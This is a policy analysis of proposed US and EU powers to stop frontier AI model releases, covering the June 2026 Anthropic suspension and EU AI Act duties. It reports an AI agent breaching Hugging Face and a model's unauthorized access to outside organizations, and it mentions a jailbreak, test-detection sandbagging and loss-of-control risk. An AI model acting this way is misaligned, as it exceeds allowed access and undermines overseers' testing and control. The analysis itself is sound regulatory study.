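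If no official can stop a release, the test is useful mainly for what others do with the result. Infrastructure operators can use it to repair their systems, and the company may decide to delay the release. A written warning could also help victims who later sued for negligence, because the company could hardly claim that it had not known of the risk. But under S. 2938 that warning might be in a classified report, which a court might never let the victims see. Congress could easily fix this by requiring the testers to publish one unclassified page before the release date, stating whether they had finished testing and whether they had advised against release.

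## Power to stop a release: emergency orders, court orders and a duty of care

A government tester without a veto can only warn the developer, but several proposals would let an official or a judge stop a model, before or after release. The FRONTIER Act would leave that decision to the Commerce Secretary, while a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge first. The government has already stopped two models, in June 2026, using an export law.

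| Power | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who decides | Finding required | How long a stop lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June | In force, but the legal basis is disputed | Commerce Department | National security concern | Until the department lifts it; 18 days in June |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | House bill, in committee | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
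| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, known from press reports | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three causes | Not reported |
| Senate negotiations | Reported talks, no public text | Federal government, subject to challenge in court | Model is unsafe | Not reported |

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organizations (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026). Three days later the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched off both models for everyone because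 it could not block only foreign users at such short notice (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found one that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's stronger model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) instead says the company knew of one narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the statement, this had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks,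 so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

Both accounts may be partly right, since a technique that finds trivial flaws in one program might find serious ones in another. The department's letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders could not judge the two accounts.

Lau and colleagues report that White House officials first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. On 26 June the department let roughly 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again. According to DW, it lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic made commitments on detecting and dealing with security problems.

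The department had acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department has often used such letters to control chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. The department cited two legal grounds: a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

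Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, so it applied to a Canadian nurse drafting an email with Fable 5 as well as to a Russian intelligence officer. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user gets answers but never receives the weights. Mayer Brown notes that the department itself had treated remote access to software as outside the export rules in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a separate bill to give the department power over remote access.

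The department could reply that a rival who collects enough of the model's answers can use them to train a copy, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work, because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country excludes compiled software, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Lawfare, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework at least "facially plausible". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the department lifted it a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

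### How section 8 would work

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the government an explicit stop power and set out a procedure for using it. Under the U.S. House text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could be narrow, such as one that cuts off anonymous accounts but leaves hospitals with access, or one that allows use only with a particular filter in place.

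The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must first apply them to the model, so a Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but may overrule that official.

Every case would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, but could skip both by explaining in writing that the danger was too imminent.

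If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. The Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide, so the decision might not come until 10 April. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April at the latest. A final order issued on 14 April would run for 90 days, to 13 July, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts.

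At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer, so the department would be reviewing its own order.

The developer could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, unless it was arguing that the law was unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington could then set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the judge disagreed with the Secretary about the risk.

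If the Secretary issued a provisional order and let it lapse, there would never be a final order for the court to review. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but a single six-week suspension could ruin a product launch. Although Congress would get a copy of the order within three days, the public might not hear of it, because the Secretary must publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones. Letting a court review any provisional order after about ten days would remove most of this problem without slowing the government down in a real emergency.

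A company that defied an order would owe up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. That is ten times the maximum for breaking the Act's other rules, but it may not be enough by itself to deter a large company. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic's revenue was running above $47 billion a year in May 2026, or about $129 million a day. A company of that size could earn more from a popular model than it paid in fines. Prison terms of up to ten years for willful violations would probably be a stronger deterrent, as would an injunction, which the Attorney General could obtain without proving irreparable harm.

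An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it exempted them, later models trained largely on the model's outputs. It would not bind a third party who had copied weights that were already public.

### Danger in a model that nobody has released

The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, not the disaster itself. If a company planned to release a finished model on 1 October that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the risk from deployment would be impending in September. Section 8 also expressly covers development and internal use, so its drafters plainly had unreleased models in mind.

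On that reading, though, the word "imminent" adds almost nothing, because any catastrophic risk that exists is present. A judge might prefer the ordinary meaning and ask whether harm was near. The short time limits and the references to emergencies would support that view. The Secretary could then lose if the company had set no release date, or if an attacker would still need a year of laboratory work after getting the model's help. But the delay before an attack would offer little protection if the developer had published the weights in the meantime.

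The literal reading is probably the better one, but the Secretary would be testing it for the first time during a crisis. Congress could settle the question by adding that a risk is imminent if a planned release would make the risk hard to reverse.

The Secretary would also have to know about the model in time to stop its release. The release report may appear only on the day of release, so the Secretary would have to rely on quarterly summaries of internal use, incident reports, voluntary tests by CAISI or a referral from a licensed verifier.

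A fair criticism of section 8 is that even a mild order requires the same grave finding as a severe one, so the section gives the government no power to step in earlier. Suppose a verifier reports that a model's biological safeguards are poor, but nobody can show an imminent danger. The department would have no clear power to require better filters or delay the release two weeks for more tests. Officials might do nothing or stretch the meaning of "imminent". A power to order one short pause would make both less likely. The main objection is that officials would use a lesser power far more often, and repeated pauses for vague reasons could turn into a licensing system that Congress never approved.

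### Whether section 8 would have reached the June order

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were above the Act's compute threshold, the June order clearly restricted their deployment, so the difficult question is why the department acted. It cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, not catastrophe. Anthropic could have argued that fear of a major cyberattack was a substantial part of the real reason, which would be enough under the clause. But the letter contained little evidence of this, and Anthropic itself maintained that the danger was minor.

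The clause therefore might well not have applied to the June order. Oddly, it also means that an official who believes a catastrophe is close must follow section 8, with its hearing and time limits, while one who claims a vaguer security concern can try another law. Congress could avoid this by making section 8 the only way to take a frontier model off the market for any safety or security reason, with exceptions for ordinary sanctions on named countries and buyers.

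Even if section 8 had applied, it might not have ended the suspension sooner. The models were unavailable to most users for 18 days, well within the 45 days in which no court could hear an ordinary challenge to a provisional order. Under the export rules, a customer went to court after 11 days. Section 8 would still have improved Anthropic's position by giving it a stated reason, conditions for lifting the order and a right to a hearing. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, argued after the June order that the government needed a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate" way to address such dangers, though it was praising the earlier House draft.

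### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides

In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a statute set out a fair process based on technical facts. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several possible designs. A government agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, or if the developer's outside evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access. It could also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

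Section 8 lacks these earlier, milder tools. The framework also suggests ways to restrain the agency, such as forbidding it from acting on its own assessment of risk, so that it could respond only to the listed failures and findings. That would stop a hostile official from inventing a danger, but it would also stop a well-informed one from using classified evidence that the evaluator had never seen.

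In October Politico reported that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft bill based on the framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for casualties and damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

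This law would regulate Anthropic, and a government order had taken two of the company's products off the market four months earlier, so it has an interest in a stop power that is narrow and hard to use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but he called it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

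The reported terms support that judgment. The draft leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers. It also requires an imminent risk, whereas Anthropic's framework would have let an agency act when an evaluator found a significant risk. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for a blocking power that went beyond the proposals then in Congress, but the company's draft, as reported, does not go as far as a bill already before the House.

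The largest difference is that section 8 would keep the model off the market during a dispute, while Anthropic's draft would let it stay on the market until the department had prepared a case and persuaded a judge. That delay could be short, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, and the framework suggests fast-track lawsuits or provisional measures for imminent risks. But even one day would be too long if a developer was about to publish a model's weights.

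In return, the developer would get an independent decision at the start instead of six weeks later. Anthropic's other disputes with the government show why that matters. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes in early 2026. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, according to the Congressional Research Service. A sensible compromise would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model for 72 hours, and for longer only with a judge's approval.

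Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with that position only if a federal law can be weaker than the FRONTIER Act on this point and still count as strong.

### The Senate talks and the duty of care

Senate negotiators have considered combining a power to stop releases with a general duty to prevent catastrophe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another unnamed person. Majority Leader John Thune (R-S.D.), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. Their bill would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. It would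 also override state AI laws. The senators had not decided how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

Newsquawk, citing the news site Punchbowl, reports that the three were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. This account is secondhand and doesn't explain the disagreements. No text seems to have been made public by 4 December. In January the Republicans will lose their Senate majority, so Thune will no longer control the Senate floor and Cruz will no longer control the Commerce Committee. Any agreement would then need new terms or at least new leaders.

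The duty of care deserves attention anyway, because it would change what companies must do more than another reporting rule would. It is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others, and drivers, doctors and manufacturers all have one. They don't have to prevent every accident. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor, Judge Learned Hand expressed what counts as reasonable in a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

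B < P × L.

Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost a developer $30 million and cut the chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving is $50 million, so a careful company would wait. If the tests would cut the chance by only half a point, the expected saving is $25 million, and the company could reasonably release the model without them. Nobody can estimate such probabilities with much confidence, but Hand's formula at least applies to each precaution separately, unlike the FRONTIER Act's benchmark.

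A duty to publish is much easier to satisfy than a duty of care. A developer might find that its filter misses one dangerous request in ten, know of a cheap fix, and release the model without it. If its release report describes all this honestly, the developer has met its duty to publish but has almost certainly breached a duty of care. A developer that installs the fix but posts its report a week late has breached only the duty to publish.

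Victims can already sue for negligence in some cases, but they generally have to wait until they are harmed and then prove what caused it. A statutory duty could let the government act earlier, as California's SB 1047 would have. Its effect would depend largely on when officials could ask for evidence. If they could demand proof of reasonable steps before a release, a company with poor test records would have to delay or risk a penalty. If they had to wait until after a disaster, companies would comply mainly out of fear of lawsuits.

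Stan describes a duty to design products "with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks". Read literally, that wording would allow a company to comply by making a sincere but incompetent effort, whereas reasonable care requires a competent one.

### A shutdown duty and a ban

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a means of shutting down their systems in an emergency, but would not restrict what they release. The June suspension suggests that this is not hard when people can reach a model only through its developer's service. Anthropic announced that it was cutting off both models on the day it received the letter. The duty would be more useful for agents that work for days on other companies' computers, because closing an account may not stop what they have already started.

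A shutdown switch does not work on model weights that other people have downloaded. Applying the shutdown duty to those copies would in effect prohibit open release, but exempting them would let a developer escape the duty by publishing the weights. Shutting down a widely used model can also harm those who rely on it, such as hospitals, so a good law would require developers to plan for partial as well as complete shutdowns.

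The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would apply much earlier. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Before Sanders introduced the bill, Semafor described his plan as a ban on superintelligence and a pause in AI development. Such a rule doesn't depend on a finding about any particular model, and it can cover systems that a company builds only for its own use. A power to stop a model's release comes too late if the greatest danger is losing control of the model during training.

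A pause is hard to define in law because the system it would forbid doesn't yet exist, and an inspector would need to be able to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. A limit on computing power would be the easiest rule to check, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. American law would also do little to stop developers in other countries, so a pause would work much better as part of an international agreement. Semafor also reported a less drastic proposal from Rep. Ro Khanna (D-Calif.), which would let development continue but require certification for new models.

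## What the European Union requires of general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets binding rules for companies that build frontier models. The rules cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

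A developer assesses its own model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports to the AI Office, but it does not need the office's approval to release the model. The common misconception that the EU licenses these models may come from a separate part of the Act, which requires high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, to go through a formal conformity assessment before sale. Amendments have postponed those rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

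### Duties for every model, and more for the most capable

The first layer of duties covers all general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's summary of its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, images or video. Under Article 53, the company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The AI Office receives the technical documentation only on request. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

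The duty to test whether a model is dangerous comes from Article 55, not from this first layer, and applies only to models with systemic risk. The legal definition of systemic risk, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers large-scale risks specific to models with "high-impact capabilities". The company must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. CSIS points out that these four duties are broadly worded and don't specify how to comply. EU legislators left the details to a code of practice because the technology was so new.

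### The 10^25 presumption

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips that needs 23 days to reach the usual US threshold would pass the EU threshold in about 56 hours.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to PPC Land, the notice must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated. Companies budget compute in advance, so the notice will often be due before training ends, and the AI Office may learn of a model months before its release.

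Taylor Wessing explains that a company can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so the Act can reach a small, efficient model that most of the US texts would not cover.

The threshold covers many more models than the US one. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in May 2026, and three above 10^26. The experts who wrote the safety part of the code had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or add tests based on capability. A low threshold is useful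 as long as the AI Office can read the reports it receives, but if hundreds of them cover ordinary models, it may overlook the few important ones.

The European Commission's guidelines on these thresholds are not legally binding, as its *General FAQ* acknowledges. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that disagrees with them should expect to argue its case in court.

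### What is voluntary, and who signed

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to draft the code.

Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they choose to sign the Code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes the Code as a guide to demonstrating compliance, but states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Under *Article 55*, a company that does not sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

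Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

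A company that signs the Code gets a known list of measures to follow, while Meta, which did not sign, has to show in its own way that it complies. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory that breaks one of the Code's measures has not automatically broken the law, because the Commission can fine it only for infringing the Act. But it loses its best evidence of compliance and would have to explain how it still met Article 55.

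### From a risk scenario to a release decision

A signatory first writes a Framework, the Code's term for a safety framework. The Framework must define levels of risk, describe the safeguards the company would need at each level, and estimate when a model will reach the next level. The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.

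It must then take each model through a full risk assessment before release. The first step is to identify the risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

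The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, the environment or democratic processes. For each risk, it writes scenarios, such as one in which a biology student uses the model to obtain and grow a dangerous virus.

Next, the company works out how the model could lead to the harm, a step the Code calls risk modelling. In the virus example, it might list the steps from choosing a strain to releasing it, find out where untrained people usually fail, and ask which of those failures the model could prevent. This shows which tests are worth running. For example, a model that can diagnose a failed laboratory procedure from a photograph may add much more risk than one that recites textbook virology.

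The company then tests the model with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", a term the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. They must also reduce the chance that the model performs below its ability because it detects a test. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period for most risks, but this is not a fixed minimum.

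The company uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may use numbers, such as a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of €5 billion in damage, or a label such as "moderate". Labels are easier to defend when data are poor, but they make it easier to hide a disagreement about the odds.

The company compares its results with the criteria in its Framework. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable capability levels, at least one of which the model has not reached. The company must also apply a safety margin. Suppose its Framework places a model in a higher risk level if it scores at least 50 percent on a virology test, and a new model scores 45 percent. If the company's earlier tests had underestimated its models by about ten points, a reasonable margin would raise the score to 55 percent, and the model would need the stronger safeguards.

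Finally, under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, signatories must first take appropriate measures, such as withholding the model or restricting access, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

Measure 4.2 is the closest EU equivalent to the ban on unsafe releases that California and New York considered. But each company writes its own criteria and applies them to its own model, and the Code sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. The Code limits this freedom by requiring each company to justify its criteria to the AI Office and explain how they keep the risk acceptable. A promise that executives will "consider" the test results would not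 be enough.

The Code is weaker on changes to the criteria. A company must record how and why it updated its Framework, and the new version must still be state of the art. But no measure clearly prevents the company from loosening a threshold after a model has failed to meet it. The AI Office could argue that this goes against the Code's purpose, but it might not receive the new version until after the model's release, since companies have five business days to provide it. A rule against applying changes to models the company has already tested would solve most of this problem.

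### When outsiders must test the model

With two exceptions, the Code requires a signatory to have outside evaluators test the model before release, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management, and must have relevant expertise and good information security.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small differences that do not materially increase the risk. The exception therefore suits a cheaper version of an existing model better than a new flagship. The company must also know the earlier model well enough to make the comparison, so it usually can't rely on a rival's model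 unless it has access to the weights.

An earlier model can serve as the reference if it went through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has its report. A model released before the Code's publication can also qualify without that assessment if the company has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This saves work on products with a long record of use, but it also lets companies skip outside testing for some new models because they resemble a model that no outsider tested.

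The second exception applies if the company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking releases, but it could also excuse a company that offers terms few evaluators would accept. The AI Office could check for this by asking for the company's correspondence with candidates.

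After release, unless the first exception applies, the company must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, for research on its risks. The company may normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Their research can expose mistakes in the original assessment, but only once the public is using the model.

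The Code's requirement for outside testing caused heated debate, according to CSIS. The Act treats outside testing as valuable but optional, so companies argued that the Code went too far. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". His argument is convincing for the most dangerous capabilities, where the company has the most to lose from a bad result. But the companies' legal objection has some force. If Meta tested a model thoroughly with its own staff, the Commission might find it hard to prove that the lack of an outside evaluator alone violated Article 55.

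### What the AI Office receives, and when

The main document is the Safety and Security Model Report, the EU's version of a release report. In it, the company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work.

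The samples are especially useful for checking reported scores. If a company reports that its model failed 90 percent of a set of hacking tasks, an expert at the AI Office might see from the samples that the model had solved most of the tasks but lost points because a software error cut off its answers. The office can ask for more samples if five are not enough.

The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. Under that exception, if a US agency tested an American developer's model using classified information, the developer might have to leave the most worrying result out of the copy it sends to the EU.

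| Event | What a signatory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Training meets the 10^25 threshold, or the company learns that it will | Notify the Commission | Two weeks |
| The company approves or updates its Framework | Give the AI Office the unredacted text | Five business days |
| Release | Provide the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later on conditions |
| Planned change that undermines the case for the model's safety | Repeat the risk assessment and update the report | Before releasing the change |
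| One of the company's most capable models stays on the market | Provide an updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Serious incident | Send an initial report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A company may delay the Model Report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. Meanwhile, it must provide an interim report with its reasons for going ahead with the release and any information that materially changes the wider picture of risk. The full test results, the samples and the outsiders' reports can come later. Even without a delay, the full report can arrive on the day of release, so the AI Office may have no time to read it before customers start using the model.

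An initial incident report is due within two days of learning that the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day limit, if the rules cover the model.

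Companies must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. California's law is stricter because it requires a large developer to publish a report on every new frontier model.

### The AI Office's powers

The office can first ask for documents and other information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can require access to the model under Article 92 and evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so.

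Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to comply with its duties, or to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Commission can also ask the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, which could settle the matter without a formal measure.

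A company that ignores one of these "requests", as the Act calls them, risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover. The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

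These powers in effect let the Commission block a model, though it would usually do so only after release. The power to restrict a model's availability seems broad enough to keep an unreleased model off the market, but the AI Office would need to know about the danger before release, when it may have only the notification and a Framework written for several models. It could learn more by asking for test results as soon as a company notifies it of a large training run. The company might reply that the Act does not yet apply to a model it is still developing.

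### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date may be more reliable because Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and deals with the office directly.

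Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not published a list of recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The first round of enforcement therefore covered copyright and paperwork at least as widely as catastrophic risk.

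According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies need not answer a simple request about certain AI systems, according to Mondaq, but can be fined for misleading replies. It would be risky to assume that answering is also optional for requests about models, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to provide information requested under Article 91.

The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, reports that the Commission said in September it was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. A spokesperson said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models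 under control.

In October Virkkunen discussed the requests at an AI summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that they concerned two incidents from the summer: an OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Virkkunen said that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring". These topics closely match those of the first set in August, so the requests are probably the same letters and not a second round.

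A request for information comes before formal proceedings and may lead to no further action, so some headlines were premature in calling this an investigation. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine, formal evaluation or restriction of a general-purpose model by 4 December.

The two incidents may also be a difficult first case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover it at the time.

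The Commission can reasonably answer that the duty to notify can begin as soon as a company knows a training run will cross the threshold, which would make little sense if the Act ignored models until release. The Code also commits its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to managing risk during development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, and the duty to notify could apply early without every later duty doing so too. The Commission's case is stronger for any model in the incidents that was already on the EU market, because a company can hardly call a product it is selling a prototype.

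## One model release under each set of rules

Developer A is an imaginary company that has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the usual US threshold and thirty times the EU's. Over the past 36 months it earned $8 billion, including $3 billion in the last year, and spent $12 billion on AI. Its staff start using the model on 1 December 2027, and it plans to release the model in the United States and Europe on 1 March 2028.

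Eight sets of rules could apply: the three state laws, the FRONTIER Act, the Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), Warner's 45-day access bill, Anthropic's draft and the EU rules. This comparison assumes that each is in force as drafted, any start-up periods are over, and none displaces another. A would then be a large developer under the state laws and a very large one under the FRONTIER Act.

### December 2027: only the staff use the model

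The EU duties begin first. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 5 × 10^14 operations a second, training would take about 69 days, so A would have to start by about 22 September to finish by the end of November. The run would pass the EU threshold within three days and the US threshold in mid-October. A has two weeks to notify the European Commission, so it would have to do so by early October at the latest, almost five months before release. If A has signed the Code of Practice, it must also decide that the risks are acceptable before its staff use the model, although it might argue that the Act itself does not yet apply.

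California requires nothing on 1 December itself. A's published framework must already explain how it manages risks from internal use. But under the statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the framework need only describe a review before A decides to use a model "extensively internally", so a trial by a few engineers might not need one. A must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk every three months. If it sent the last one on 30 November, the next is due at the end of February, just before release. Because the statute says "any", a company that made no assessment may not have to send a summary at all. The FRONTIER Act requires a summary of "an assessment", so it seems to require the company to make one.

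New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires summaries every three months, and it bars A from developing or operating the model in the state until A files a statement of its owners and contacts. The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If A kept the model in its California offices until March, the law would not cover that internal use, but it probably would if A gave even one team in Manhattan access.

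In Illinois, A's internal use begins after the law takes effect but before the framework and audit duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives these dates as 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028. Large developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of internal-use risk, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These summaries are probably already due in December, since Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that most of the law's provisions start in 2027.

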